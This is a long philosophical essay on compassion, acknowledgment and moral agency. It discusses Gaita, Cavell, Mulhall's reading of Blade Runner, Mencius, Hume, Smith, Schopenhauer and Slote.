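People sometimes laugh at another's pain as spontaneously as they pity it. If concepts grow out of unreflective reactions, it is unclear why they should grow only out of kind ones. Kronqvist observes that someone may react to a person in pain by mocking him or hurting him further, and that such reactions also help to form our psychological concepts. Winch (2021) treats this as an important objection in *Unity*, which he wrote in German for a 1987 conference, and responds to it in a discussion of Wittgenstein, Simone Weil and Plato.

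Hertzberg's reading of Gaita contains one possible reply. Hertzberg argues that compassion and evil both depend on people sharing certain responses. A bully who twists a boy's arm wants the boy to suffer, so bending a hinge would not satisfy him. Like a compassionate person, he can see the boy's face as calling for pity, but he denies or defies its authority.

This explains how cruelty is possible, but not why pity should have the authority. Gaita could again point to ordinary language, since English has "callous" and "heartless" for people who feel no pity but no matching reproach for people who fail to enjoy another's pain. That is some evidence that pity has a privileged place in these concepts. A skeptic will answer that the vocabulary only records what most people believe about right and wrong, and vocabulary alone cannot settle the matter. Kronqvist prefers to read Wittgenstein's remark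 as expressing a personal commitment. She worries that philosophers who present it as a neutral description of how people react will introduce their own view of which reactions are valuable without acknowledging it.

Another objection is that Gaita's appeal to humanity privileges one species. He takes the charge seriously, and describes a speciesist as someone who treats membership of the species *Homo sapiens* as morally important when it isn't, much as a racist treats skin color. Hertzberg thinks the charge rests on a misunderstanding of how people use the words "He's a human being". Someone who shouts them at a gang beating a man is trying to make the attackers realize what they are doing. The speaker isn't correcting a mistake about the man's species, since the gang already knows he is human, and people who brutalize others often do things to them that nobody would do to an object or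 an animal. The words work like "He too is somebody's son!", which no one takes as a slight on creatures without parents.

Gaita is more vulnerable to the objection when he explains where the relevant responses come from. He writes that beings who do not look and behave like us cannot elicit them, and that we cannot tell in advance what will count as looking and behaving like us: "We have to see how we respond." Hertzberg jokes that a person would then have to check in a mirror whether he was showing compassion before deciding what to do. Hertzberg also denies that compassion depends on a thought about likeness. The nun did not need to remind herself that the patients were human beings like her. On his view, people form the idea of a common humanity by reflecting on responses they already have.

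Hertzberg draws support from David Cockburn, who considers a fly that seems to be in pain and a squid that seems to be afraid. According to Cockburn, observers can see a resemblance between the squid's flight and a human being's because they can already see the squid as afraid. They don't first measure the physical resemblance and then infer fear from it. The account therefore doesn't require a creature to look human in order to count. It gives less guidance about creatures that people don't respond to. Hertzberg himself mentions fox hunters who love their dogs and horses but disregard the fox, and an account that starts from responses has to explain what the hunters are getting wrong when they feel nothing for it.

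Hertzberg mainly criticizes Gaita for drawing lines too sharply. Gaita distinguishes people who have a serious use for the idea that every individual is unconditionally precious from people who do not. He also discusses a white slave owner who rescues an injured slave, saying that he can't leave a human being lying there. Gaita holds that the owner recognizes some fellowship with the slave but cannot recognize his full humanity while he continues to own him. Hertzberg replies that recognition comes in many forms and degrees. Compared with the brutal staff, the devoted psychiatrists recognized their patients' humanity, but compared with the nun, they belittled it.

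Hertzberg tests Gaita's treatment of racism with two variations on M. The first, A, says much the same thing about the Vietnamese mothers, but she would react the same way to mothers in the slums of Rio de Janeiro or of her own country. Race plays no part in her conscious reasoning, and these women feel distant to her. The second, Z, feels strong sympathy for the Vietnamese mothers, but she has accepted the teaching that Asians lack deep feelings, and she would suppress her sympathy to support a racist cause. Hertzberg suspects that most racists fall somewhere between the two. He concludes that racism is continuous with the common failure to care about people who seem remote, and that Gaita tends to write as if racism always had an explicit system of thought at its core.

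Tarasenko-Struc thinks this last point cannot be right, because Gaita holds that our basic awareness of other people does not take the form of beliefs. That is a fair defense of Gaita's considered view, and it would let him count A's coldness as a failure of recognition. But it does not answer Hertzberg's point about degrees. Almost everyone is like A towards somebody. If such failures stopped someone from being a moral agent, hardly anyone would be one, and people could not blame M for her remark or the slave owner for keeping slaves. Gaita's cases of blindness to particular people are therefore cases of moral agents going wrong, and only an inability to be moved by anyone could threaten agency itself.

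## Cavell and Mulhall on acknowledgment and its denial

In *Knowing and Acknowledging*, an essay from his collection *Must We Mean What We Say?* (1969), the American philosopher Stanley Cavell distinguished knowing that someone is suffering from acknowledging it, which means responding to what one knows. The priest in the parable of the Good Samaritan knew that the man was wounded but failed to acknowledge his suffering when he walked past.

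### Why knowing is not enough

Cavell explains the distinction with the example of being late, which Witherspoon develops in *From Deflection to Acknowledgment*. A teacher hurrying to class sees from his watch that he is late. He can begin the class as though nothing were wrong, or he can say "I know I'm late" and apologize. He knows the same fact either way, but by saying it he accepts some responsibility for it, and his students can reasonably ask whether it will happen again. Acknowledging being late requires knowing it, but plenty of people know they are late and never acknowledge it. Cavell says acknowledgment goes beyond knowledge because it requires a person to "do something or reveal something" on the basis of what he knows.

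Cavell writes that "your suffering makes a claim upon me" and that being certain of it is not enough. Suppose a man comes home to find his wife lying in a dark room with a headache. He can acknowledge her pain by lowering his voice or bringing her a painkiller. If he sees how she is and switches on the radio, telling him again that her head hurts won't help. Cavell even says that someone who does not acknowledge pain does not know what "being in pain" means, which brings him close to Gaita's claim about pity. Taken literally, this is too strong. A husband who switches on the radio out of spite knows what a headache is, because he expects the noise to make hers worse.

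Cavell is more convincing on the difference between failing to know and failing to acknowledge. In a passage quoted in Saito's *Acknowledgment Beyond Empathy*, he says that a failure to know might just be a blank, while a failure to acknowledge is "the presence of something". His examples are confusion, indifference, callousness, exhaustion and coldness. The lifeguard's exhaustion and M's coldness towards the Vietnamese mothers would both fit this list. If the husband had no idea that his wife was ill, there is little more to explain about the radio, but if he knew, we want to ask what kept him from acknowledging it. Cavell later thought that his essay had not taken this idea far enough. According to Witherspoon, he felt that philosophers often describe avoidance or rejection of other people as ignorance of them.

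Acknowledgment need not be kind. Cavell says that people faced with suffering may feel sympathy, *Schadenfreude* (pleasure in another's misfortune) or nothing at all, and he uses "acknowledgment" as a standard for judging these responses, not as the name of one of them. A judge who tells a convicted man that she knows prison will separate him from his children, and then sends him there, has acknowledged his suffering without relieving it. Acknowledgment also doesn't guarantee good behavior afterwards. A man who has told his wife "I know you have a headache" may still forget and slam the door, but she can then call him inconsiderate rather than just unobservant.

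A bully who gloats over a boy's pain is a harder case, because he knows about the pain and makes sure the boy is aware of that. On Witherspoon's account, to acknowledge someone's pain is also to accept the responsibilities that come with knowing about it. The bully accepts none, so he fails to acknowledge the pain he enjoys. That seems right, but it makes acknowledgment a moral notion from the start, so the account offers no independent argument against a skeptic who doubts that people owe one another any response to suffering.

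If acknowledgment does not depend on a particular feeling, the dutiful helper at the river may have acknowledged the drowning man as fully as the helper who felt horror. She knew he was in danger and responded by going in. But good behavior alone isn't enough for acknowledgment. Witherspoon imagines someone who tells a philosopher friend that her heart is broken. He replies that she gives every appearance of having a broken heart, that he cannot strictly confirm it, and that he will treat her accordingly, then offers a hug and a tissue. This would be infuriating, and it would be worse to discover later that he had kept such doubts to himself. People want others to know what they are going through as well as to treat them properly.

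### Deflection

Cavell thinks that philosophers who doubt that anyone can know another's mind begin from a disturbing truth, which is that a person may be in pain while nobody else knows or cares, and others may be in pain without his knowing. But the discussion soon turns to whether two people can have the very same pain, and at this point, Cavell says, the issue has become "deflected".

He also argues that solving the puzzle would not help. Against Ayer's claim that nobody can share another's pain, Cavell imagines two brothers, First and Second. Second suffers everything that happens to First, so when someone whips First, both writhe in agony, even if miles apart. Cavell sees no reason to deny that they have literally the same pain. But Second cannot tell from his own agony that anyone else is in agony. To learn that, he would have to see First or hear from him, as anyone else would. So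 even with perfect access to another's pain, people would still need the ordinary ways of finding out about each other.

Witherspoon describes an everyday version of deflection. A man fails to notice that a colleague is upset by the way a meeting is going. Afterwards, "I did not realize" can turn into "I cannot really know whether my colleague was upset". The second thought sounds more modest, and it excuses him, even though he could have looked at her face or asked her.

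In "The Difficulty of Reality and the Difficulty of Philosophy" (in *Philosophy and Animal Life*, 2008), the philosopher Cora Diamond took up Cavell's term "deflection" and made it central to her account of how philosophers evade what she calls difficulties of reality. Suppose a woman comes back from a slaughterhouse too distressed to eat, and her friends begin to debate whether cattle have rights. They may argue well and even reach the conclusion she would want, but they have turned what she saw into a topic and have not responded to her or the cattle in any other way.

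A desire to know more can also take the place of acknowledgment. Saito cites Shakespeare's Othello, who demands "ocular proof" of his wife's infidelity and is too preoccupied with evidence to listen to her. *I Want to Know More About You* (2018), an essay on the film *Chinatown*, takes up Cavell's idea that treating our relations with others as a matter of knowledge can itself harm them.

The charge of deflection is easy to overuse, though. An anesthetist who wonders whether a motionless patient can feel the surgeon's knife is asking a theoretical question about another's suffering because she cares about the answer. Her question differs from the one about the colleague because the answer would change what she does next. The friends in the slaughterhouse example might defend themselves the same way if their debate led them to stop eating beef.

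### The slaveowner

In Part Four of *The Claim of Reason* (1979), Cavell considers soul-blindness, his term for an inability to see human beings as human beings. He doubts that even slaveowners who said their slaves were not human could fully mean it. Zhu (2019) sets out Cavell's reasons in *Being Ordinary beyond Ideology in Politics and Philosophy*. A slaveowner who wants a black hand to serve him at table would not be satisfied with a black paw. He treats his slaves as more or less human all day long, much as the masters in Wittgenstein's story must have done.

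According to Cavell, the slaveowner denies his own relation to the slaves. He believes that "there are kinds of humans", and that he need not answer to this kind as he answers to his neighbors. Cavell thinks that people find this more frightening than soul-blindness, because slavery shows that some human beings can treat others this way although they "know, or all but know," that the others are human. People are more comfortable saying that the owners didn't regard the slaves as human at all. As Zhu reads Cavell, those who say this are also evading something, because the same reasoning lets them avoid asking whom their own society has cast out and whether they consented to it.

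Later writers use "soul-blindness" more broadly. *Soul-Blindness, Police Orders and Black Lives Matter* (2016) treats it as a basic injustice in how people perceive others, and defines it as a failure to see others or ourselves as human in an ethical rather than a biological sense. The slaveowner would be soul-blind by this definition, though Zhu argues that Cavell did not think so. The disagreement is partly verbal, but it affects whom we blame and for what. Blindness suggests an inability, which people don't usually blame others for, but a slaveowner who knows, or all but knows, what he is doing is refusing to acknowledge the people he enslaves.

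Cavell's own words favor Zhu's reading, but "refusal" suggests a moment of decision that many slaveowners may never have had. A boy who grew up on a plantation learned whom to greet and whom to ignore before he was able to refuse anyone acknowledgment. The broader use of "soul-blindness" partly fits him, because his reactions would have to change. He becomes open to blame as he gets evidence that these reactions are wrong and avoids thinking about it.

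### *Blade Runner*

The British philosopher Stephen Mulhall, in *Picturing the Human (Body and Soul)*, examines acknowledgment and its denial in Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982). The film is set in a future Los Angeles. The Tyrell Corporation grows artificial people, called replicants, from genetic material to do dirty and dangerous work away from Earth. They live for only four years. When some escape to Earth, police officers called blade runners hunt them down and kill them, which the police call "retirement". Captain Bryant, the boss of a blade runner named Deckard, calls replicants "skinjobs".

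Blade runners identify replicants with the Voight-Kampff test, which uses a machine to measure blushing, changes in the pupils and other bodily signs of emotion. The theory is that replicants have no empathy and that their bodily responses show this. Rachael, who does not know she is a replicant, fails the test when Deckard gives it to her, and he takes this as simple proof that she isn't human.

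Mulhall rejects the theory behind the test, that empathy is what makes someone human. Tyrell, whose company makes the replicants, explains that they lack empathy because it gave them short lives and few memories. He has given Rachael somebody else's memories, and Deckard has trouble detecting that she is a replicant. Mulhall infers that the lack of empathy is a matter of degree and that replicants could outgrow it, as children outgrow their immaturity. He also points to Bryant, whom the film likens to policemen who used racial slurs. Bryant has no feeling for replicants, yet nobody doubts that he is human.

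Bryant is a good counterexample to the test, but he shows less about moral agency, which is not the same as being human. For all the audience knows, he would weep at a friend's funeral. Like M, he may withhold from one group what he readily gives to others, so his case does not show what to say about a person who could not feel for anyone.

Mulhall looks at how other people respond to the replicants rather than at what the replicants feel. Deckard shoots the replicant Zhora in the back, and she crashes through shop windows in slow motion. Viewers see a woman in pain and accept Deckard's remorse. When he shoots another replicant, Pris, a second time to stop her thrashing limbs, viewers understand that he is putting her out of her misery. They don't first infer that she has a mind. Mulhall takes these scenes to dramatize Wittgenstein's remark that the human body is the best picture of the human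 soul.

Deckard takes longer than the audience to respond in this way to Rachael. When she startles him in an elevator, he points his gun at her. She follows him to his apartment for reassurance, and he recites her most private memories and says they belong to Tyrell's niece. He sees that he has hurt her, clumsily tries to take it back, and then wants her to leave. Later she saves his life by shooting Leon, a replicant who is about to kill him. Deckard promises never to hunt her, but only to repay a debt. She asks whether he has ever taken the test himself, and gets no answer. She remembers piano lessons that may have been the niece's, so she then plays to find out whether she can. He tells her, "You play beautifully." Mulhall admires the tact of this reply, which credits her with the playing without mentioning the lessons.

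Rachael then tries to leave, and Deckard slams the door, pushes her against the wall and makes her repeat "Kiss me" and "I want you" after him. Mulhall concedes that the scene has overtones of rape, but argues that Rachael does want Deckard but cannot trust feelings that may belong to someone else, and that Deckard believes he is helping her to express them. This reading is generous to Deckard, given that he stops her from leaving. But Mulhall's main criticism, that an acknowledgment one person forces from another is not an acknowledgment, holds whether or not we accept that reading.

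In the film's climax, Roy Baty, the leader of the escaped replicants, hunts Deckard through a derelict building, breaks his fingers and drives him out onto the roof. Deckard slips and is about to fall when Roy, himself close to death, pulls him up. Roy tells him that living in fear is what it is to be a slave. Mulhall regards the chase as a lesson that puts Deckard, for a few minutes, in the condition replicants live in all their lives. Another viewer might say that Roy took pity on him. On either reading, Roy saves the man the police sent to kill him, even though they would kill him for lacking empathy.

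Before he dies, Roy talks about the things he has seen, which will be lost with him. "All I could do was sit there and watch him die," Deckard says. Mulhall thinks no response could have acknowledged Roy better. The replicants came to Earth hoping for longer lives, as if a few more decades would make them human. On Mulhall's view, which he draws from Martin Heidegger, mortality has little to do with length of life. A mortal creature could die at any moment, and this is as true of Deckard as of Roy. Deckard watches without pretending that he could prevent Roy's death or share it, and in doing so he treats it as the death of another human being.

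Cavell says that suffering calls for "whatever can be done", and Deckard can do nothing for Roy except stay. The same behavior would have been monstrous if Deckard had sat by a river with a lifebuoy at his feet and watched a man drown. When he returns to Rachael, he asks whether she loves him and trusts him, and this time she can choose her answers.

### Can the denier be wrong?

Mulhall thinks it is misleading to ask whether Deckard or Bryant is right about the replicants. Replicants behave in every way that leads people to speak of pain, anger or love. He argues that there is nothing more to being a person than meeting these criteria, so there is no hidden fact to discover. Bryant can see everything that Deckard sees but takes a different attitude to it, and neither attitude is right or wrong in the sense of matching or failing to match the facts. Mulhall concludes that the humanity of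 replicants, and of all human beings, is "in the hands of their fellows" and "withers" if others deny it.

Many philosophers would dispute the claim that no hidden fact remains. The actress who plays Zhora behaves as if she were in pain, and viewers wince, but she isn't in pain. Mulhall could answer that her wider behavior reveals the pretense, since she gets up after the take and goes to lunch. This answers the acting case, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks philosophical zombies are possible, because a zombie's behavior would never reveal that it feels nothing. Cavell is more cautious. According to Zhu, he holds that criteria tell us what a thing is but cannot prove that it exists. Mulhall also makes his case easier by choosing replicants, which are living organisms, and he acknowledges that the film bypasses the problems mechanical robots would raise.

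Even if Mulhall is right about the facts, his conclusion seems to imply that Bryant is not mistaken. If the replicants' humanity depended on acknowledgment, and every human being in Los Angeles took Bryant's side, the replicants would not be human and Bryant would have denied nothing. McMahan raised a similar objection to Gaita's account of worth. Mulhall cannot accept this result, because he also says that the film indicts the whole human race for denying the humanity of its replicant slaves, and humans could be guilty of that only if the replicants had a humanity to deny.

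Elsewhere Mulhall suggests a way to avoid this problem. He says that a human form and sufficiently complex behavior make someone eligible for treatment as a human being, but that nobody can become fully human unless others acknowledge them. A child whom nobody speaks to or comforts will grow up stunted. She depends on other people to flourish, but she has standing as a child whether or not they acknowledge her, so the adults who neglect her wrong her. On this reading, the replicants' claim on Bryant doesn't depend on his granting it, and he is wrong to refuse.

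This also fits better with Cavell's account of acknowledgment. A person can acknowledge only what he knows, so there must already be something for him to know. *Passing Judgment, Conceding Perfection* quotes Cavell's reply to readers who thought he had given up on knowledge. Cavell says he offers acknowledging as an interpretation of knowing, not as "an alternative" to it. He admits that he has no confident answer to how he knows that there are other human beings, and that nobody can show him a mark or feature that would settle it. Bryant could therefore be wrong about the replicants even if nobody could prove it to him.

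### What denial does to the denier

Mulhall's boldest claim about humanity is that "to deny it in others is to deny it in oneself". He must mean that when Bryant denies the humanity of replicants, his own humanity withers too. He cannot mean that Bryant stops being human, since he uses Bryant to show that a man without empathy for replicants still counts as human. He also cannot mean that Bryant stops being a moral agent, if Bryant is to bear any blame. It is unclear whether saying that Bryant's humanity withers describes something that happens to him or only condemns what he does.

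Mulhall's claim could be about cause and effect. Deckard kills for a living, and he has become a man who draws a gun on a startled woman and cannot comfort her when he makes her cry. Perhaps such work coarsens people, but one film can't establish that. Psychological studies of people who turn away from suffering would be better evidence. There would probably be exceptions, such as a slaveowner who is a loving father and a loyal friend, and who sleeps soundly.

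Mulhall's wording suggests a stronger claim, since he says that refusing to acknowledge another's humanity "constitutes" a denial of one's own. If being fully human includes acknowledging others, then the slaveowner falls short even if his conduct never troubles him, and no psychological study could show otherwise. But the claim then adds very little to the charge that he refused to acknowledge his slaves. If he asked what harm he had done himself, the only answer would be that he had failed to acknowledge them, which he already knew.

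Witherspoon's account of conversation suggests a more definite loss. People often find out what they think by saying it to someone else, and they correct their view of themselves in light of the reply. This works only if the other person is free to disagree. A slaveowner who asks a slave whether he is a good master learns nothing from hearing yes. Deckard is in the same position when he makes Rachael say "I want you", because words he forces her to say are no evidence of what she wants. When he later asks whether she loves him, he can learn something from her answer. The slaveowner suffers this loss whether or not he minds it. The loss is also limited, since his wife and neighbors can tell him what they think of him, and he may not care what he could have learned from his slaves.

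Rachael's question about the test raises another difficulty for Deckard. If her tears and her piano playing are no evidence that she is more than a machine, it is hard to see why his own behavior should persuade anyone that he is. He could appeal to his birth, as the slaveowner appeals to kinds of humans, but then he has to explain why origin should matter more than everything a person says and does. This argument shows that Deckard has no good reason to treat Rachael as he does, but not that he has injured himself.

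So denial does harm the denier, though less than Mulhall claims. It spoils his relations with the people he denies, and it may coarsen him in general. Neither effect explains why the denial is wrong. Zhora loses more than Deckard does when he shoots her in the back, and Gaita's complaint about theories that neglect the victim would apply to anyone who put the damage to Deckard first. Mulhall avoids this by beginning with what replicants need from other people and then adding the harm to the denier.

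## Compassion and another's peril as the source of morality

Mencius, a Confucian philosopher in fourth-century BCE China, believed that people become good by developing reactions they already have, such as alarm at another's danger. In eighteenth-century Scotland, David Hume and Adam Smith explained much of morality through sympathy. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer argued that only compassion gives an action moral worth. Emmanuel Levinas, who wrote his main works in France after the Second World War, also began from another person's danger, but he did not think that morality rests on anyone's feelings about it.

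### The child at the well

Mencius says that anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion. He rules out three selfish explanations for this reaction: wanting to get on good terms with the child's parents, wanting praise from friends and neighbors, and disliking the sound of the child's screams.

In his translation of the *Mencius*, Eno (2016) stresses that the onlooker comes upon the child suddenly. The onlooker has no time to think about parents or neighbors, but could still act from the third motive, a dislike of screaming, which can be as sudden as compassion. Mencius simply denies that this is the motive. He could have added that someone who only disliked the noise would be content if the child fell silently.

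Eno also points out that Mencius is describing what people would feel, not what they would do. The man who walked past the river may have felt a jolt of alarm and kept walking, so his case would not refute Mencius. This modest claim was enough for Mencius's argument with the followers of Yang Zhu. On one plausible reconstruction, Yang Zhu held that human nature aims at self-preservation, so the sacrifices Confucians praised were unnatural. A single moment of unselfish alarm shows that human nature includes more than the drive for self-preservation.

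However, readers who picture the child at the well and feel a little alarm learn only about their own reaction, which cannot establish that everyone would feel the same. Allinson (1992) suggests that the example mirrors and activates people's natural goodness more than it proves it.

Mencius calls the reaction a "sprout" of benevolence. He thinks people have three other sprouts: a sense of shame, which can grow into righteousness, a sense of deference, into propriety, and a sense of right and wrong, into wisdom. So he does not derive all of morality from compassion, and the dutiful helper at the river might be drawing on one of the other sprouts. He calls these reactions sprouts because they are unreliable at first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mencius*, he thinks most people need enough to eat, moral education and their own effort to develop them.

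Mencius also says that whoever lacks the feeling of compassion is not human, and he says the same about the other three feelings he calls sprouts of virtue. If he means this as a definition, it fits badly with his idea of human nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Mencius and his contemporaries took a thing's nature to be what it will develop in a healthy environment. Speech belongs to human nature, although some people never learn to speak, and orange trees bear fruit by nature, although most orange seeds never germinate. By this standard, a human being could lack compassion. Mencius's comparison of the four sprouts to the four limbs also allows for this, since people can lose a limb.

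Mencius may instead mean it as a reproach. Elsewhere he says that well-fed people who have had no instruction come close to being animals, and that to follow his philosophical rivals is to be an animal. He also describes a mountain so bare that visitors assume it never had trees, though it once did. A person who seems to feel nothing for others may likewise have had the sprouts and lost them. Mencius therefore supports the developmental claim that people become good through such reactions. He gives much less support to the idea that an adult without them could not be held responsible, since he says that people who claim they cannot develop their sprouts are robbing themselves.

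### The ox and the sheep

King Xuan of Qi once asked Mencius whether a man like him could protect his people. Mencius replied with a story he had heard about the king. Servants were leading an ox past the royal hall to slaughter it and consecrate a new bell with its blood. The king could not bear its whimpering, which made him think of an innocent man going to his execution, so he told them to spare it and use a sheep. His subjects thought he was being stingy. Mencius believed that the king had acted from compassion, and that he had substituted a sheep because he had seen the ox but not the sheep.

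The king's own subjects were suffering from his wars and taxes. Mencius told him that nobody should believe a king could be kind to an ox but not to his people, just as nobody would believe a man who claimed he could lift half a ton but not a feather. He compared the king to someone who says he can't help an old man crack his joints when he simply doesn't want to, rather than someone who says he can't carry a mountain over the sea, which nobody can do. In the terms used earlier, Mencius was accusing the king of refusal.

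Mencius wanted the king to "extend" his compassion. The king had noticed an ox's suffering, felt for it and acted. He now had to see that his subjects' suffering was similar and respond in the same way. But it is unclear how noticing a similarity could make anyone feel or do anything, a problem that the American philosopher David Nivison brought to Western scholars' attention. The king might agree that the cases are alike and feel nothing new. He might even decide that he had been too soft on the ox, which would be just as consistent. Mencius must therefore assume that the king was right about the ox, and that through his compassion he had seen something about suffering that he was overlooking in his subjects. Wang Yangming, a later Confucian influenced by Mencius, went further and held that people who "know" what is right but do not act on it do not yet know it.

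Warp, Weft, and Way's *Ability and cultivation in Mencius 2A/6* describes one common reading of the passage about the well, in which people gradually cultivate their compassion into full benevolence. Even if people do become good this way, Mencius did not let officials wait for it. One official proposed to lower a heavy tax slightly and leave the rest of the reform until the following year. Mencius compared him to a man who steals a neighbor's chicken every day and offers to cut down to one a month. The official had to act at once on the judgment that the tax was wrong, even if he did not yet feel compassion for the peasants.

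People feel most for those who are near them, and Mencius thought this was partly as it should be. Followers of the philosopher Mozi wanted people to care for everyone impartially. Mencius asked one of them whether he felt the same affection for a neighbor's baby as for his own nephew. Mencius thought the answer was obviously no, and he took this to show that impartial care was impractical and contrary to human nature.

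That may justify a special concern for relatives, but it doesn't justify the king's treatment of the sheep, which mattered less to him only because he hadn't seen it. Mencius did not object to this treatment. He said that a good man who has heard an animal's voice cannot bear to eat its flesh, and so keeps his distance from the kitchen. Perhaps this distance protects his sensitivity, but it also lets him eat meat without being moved by what happened to the animal.

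### Sympathy at a distance

Hume tried to explain how another person's trouble can affect us at all. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he says that people are largely incapable of passion or action without pleasure or pain. So for someone else's pain to move me, it must somehow become painful to me.

For Hume, sympathy works in steps. I see signs of a feeling in another person, such as tears, and form an idea of what he feels. An idea, for Hume, is a faint copy of an experience. But I am always vividly aware of myself, and because the other person resembles me, and may also be near me or related to me, some of that vividness passes to my idea of his feeling. If the idea becomes lively enough, it turns into the feeling itself. Seeing the causes of a feeling can have the same effect as seeing its signs. Hume says that he would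 feel pity and terror from watching someone lay out the instruments and heat the irons for an operation, which in his time was done without anesthetics.

Hume says that we never perceive another's passion directly and have to infer it from its causes and effects. He therefore puts a kind of knowledge before being moved, an order that Winch and Gaita reject. The inference is quick and habitual, though, and the person making it need not notice it.

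If moral judgments depend on sympathy, they should vary as sympathy does. We feel more for people close to us than for strangers in another country, yet we don't think honesty is a greater virtue in a neighbor than in a foreigner. Hume answers that we learn to judge character from a common point of view, by considering how people affect those who deal with them. A man may love his own diligent servant more than he loves Marcus Brutus, who died centuries ago, but he will not say the servant is the better man, because he knows he would admire Brutus more if Brutus were equally close to him. People need this shared standpoint to discuss anyone's character without constantly contradicting one another.

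A critic can reply that a corrected sympathy may no longer be a feeling. Hume nearly concedes this when he says that experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, or at least our language where the sentiments are too stubborn to change. The man who ranks Brutus above his servant may feel little for Brutus. Hume compares this correction to the way we judge a distant house to be large although it looks small. The comparison supports part of his view, since people learn to judge the size of distant houses by seeing houses up close, and they may similarly need to have felt sympathy for some people in order to judge others fairly. But they can make those judgments with little feeling, and may then not be moved to act.

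Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume says that a person who lacks a good motive that other people have, such as gratitude, may hate himself for it and do the right thing from a sense of duty, hoping to acquire the motive through practice. The dutiful helper is close to this person. For Hume, though, her sense of duty substitutes for a missing feeling, and she would have no such duty if people in general lacked feelings of that kind.

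Smith gave imagination a larger role than his friend Hume did. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) he says that we sympathize by putting ourselves in the other's situation, so we may feel what he does not. We pity a man who has lost his reason, although he may be laughing and singing. Smith also saw how little distant suffering disturbs people. If an earthquake swallowed China, he wrote, a humane European would express his sorrow, reflect on the uncertainty of life and perhaps on the damage to trade, and then go back to his business. If he were going to lose his little finger the next day, he would lie awake all night. But "provided he never saw them", as *On China's Earthquake Once Again* (Adam Smith's Lost Legacy, 2012) quotes the passage, he would snore soundly over the ruin of a hundred million people.

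Writers often stop there, but Smith then asks whether this man would let the hundred million die to save his finger. He thinks the idea would horrify anyone, and wonders why people's active principles are often so generous when their passive feelings are so selfish. *Adam Smith on the Nature of Human Virtue* (Harper's, 2008) reprints his answer, which is that "reason, principle, conscience" holds self-love in check, rather than "that feeble spark of benevolence". Smith also calls this the man within and the great judge of our conduct. He says this judge reminds each of us that we are only one of many and no more important than anyone else.

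Smith's answer is a problem for the view that compassion is the source of morality, since he says compassion is too weak for that role. He still thinks sympathy helps to form the conscience. The man within is an imagined impartial spectator, and people learn to imagine him by noticing how others see and judge them. Someone who had never entered into another's point of view could hardly do that. But in the earthquake example, conscience is what stops the man from sacrificing the Chinese to save his finger.

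### Schopenhauer on moral worth

Smith adds that we overcome self-love through a love of what is honorable and of the dignity of our own characters. Schopenhauer would have seen self-love in this too. He argued in *On the Basis of Morality* that an action has moral worth only if its ultimate aim is someone else's good. He submitted the essay for a Danish prize in 1839, but the judges refused him the prize even though he was the only entrant.

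Schopenhauer starts from the premise that every action has a motive, and that every motive ultimately concerns the well-being or suffering of either the agent or someone else. If it concerns the agent's own, the action is egoistic and has no moral worth, even if it does a great deal of good. A merchant who gives to a hospital to improve his reputation, or to secure a place in heaven, is looking after himself. An action can therefore have moral worth only if another person's well-being or suffering moves the agent directly, as his own ordinarily does. Schopenhauer calls this compassion and thinks it happens every day. Malice is also directly concerned with another person, but it seeks to make him suffer.

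Schopenhauer insists that in compassion we feel another's pain as his, and remain aware that he is the sufferer. He does not require us to feel pity each time we act. Compassion leads people to adopt principles, such as never harming anyone, which they can draw on when the feeling is absent. The worn-out lifeguard could thus still act with moral worth, provided that her principle came from compassion, but a helper who had never felt compassion could not.

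Schopenhauer illustrates his view with two young men, Caius and Titus, who each plan to murder a rival in love and then decide against it. Caius explains that he could not have willed his maxim as a law for everyone, or gives some other reason from a moral philosophy textbook. Titus says that when he began preparing, he saw for the first time what was going to happen to his rival and was overcome with pity. Schopenhauer asks which is the better man and expects every honest reader to choose Titus.

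Most readers will probably agree with Schopenhauer, because Caius seems to have thought about everything except the man he was about to kill. Gaita makes a similar complaint about theories that neglect the victim. But the example compares compassion with a rather stilted set of reasons. If Caius had said, "I had no right to take his life," he would have been thinking about his rival without necessarily pitying him. Schopenhauer's first premise allows this reason only if it comes down to somebody's well-being. The premise is also hard to square with a woman who returns a billionaire's lost wallet or keeps a promise to a dead friend. She may be thinking of what belongs to someone or what she owes, and it seems wrong to deny her action all moral worth. Immanuel Kant located moral worth in acting from duty. Schopenhauer replied that a duty makes no sense without a reward or punishment behind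 it, but the woman who returns the wallet seems to act from just such a duty.

Schopenhauer's metaphysical explanation of compassion also weakens his case for it. He thought that individuals are separate only in the world as it appears to us, and that in reality we are one. This would explain how another's pain can move me. But if the other person and I are really the same being, then in helping him I am helping myself, which is what Schopenhauer meant by egoism.

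Even if he is right about moral worth, it doesn't follow that only compassionate people are moral agents. An egoist's actions have no moral worth on his account, but the egoist may still be to blame for them.

### Slote's answer to bias

The American philosopher Michael Slote defends a modern version of the view that morality rests on feeling. In his *Reply to Noddings, Cottingham, Driver, and Baier* (2010), the standard of right and wrong is fully developed empathic concern for others, and an action is wrong if it shows a lack of such concern. A Mafia member may be more upset about forgetting to take his child to the circus than about killing a stranger, but that only shows that his empathy is incomplete.

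Experiments have found biases in empathy, which Slote proposes to correct with more empathy. Parents can draw a child's attention to the pain she has caused another child until she feels bad about it, and education can later do the same for distant people. Unlike Smith, Slote sees no need for another faculty to correct these biases.

Slote does not want to remove every bias, though. Suppose a mine has collapsed, and the money needed to rescue the trapped miners could instead buy safety equipment that would save more lives in the future. Slote thinks empathy favors the miners in danger now, and that it is right to rescue them unless the equipment would save enormously more lives. He also holds that, other things being equal, it is worse to ignore someone whose trouble one can see than someone whose trouble one only knows about. This position is more consistent than Mencius's treatment of the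 sheep, since Slote says openly that seeing the sufferer makes a moral difference.

Another question is when empathy counts as fully developed. Slote wants education to overcome the mafioso's indifference to strangers but to leave the preference for trapped miners in place. He says that fully developed empathy matches our considered moral judgments. But if we use those judgments to decide which biases to keep, then the judgments, not empathy, set the standard. To avoid this, Slote would need a description of mature empathy that doesn't depend on already knowing which actions are right.

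Slote also compares a psychopath, someone without empathy for anyone, to a blind person. The blind person cannot fully understand claims about redness, but they are still true. Likewise, a father who is a psychopath has an obligation to his daughter, although he cannot fully understand it or make moral judgments of his own. This constitutive claim about moral concepts separates having an obligation from being able to grasp it. The father's standing as a moral agent is doubtful on the definition used here, because it is unclear how he could act for a reason he cannot grasp.

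The philosopher John Cottingham asked how another person's actual or possible feelings can have authority over someone who lacks them. Slote answered that morality may not need a notion of authority.

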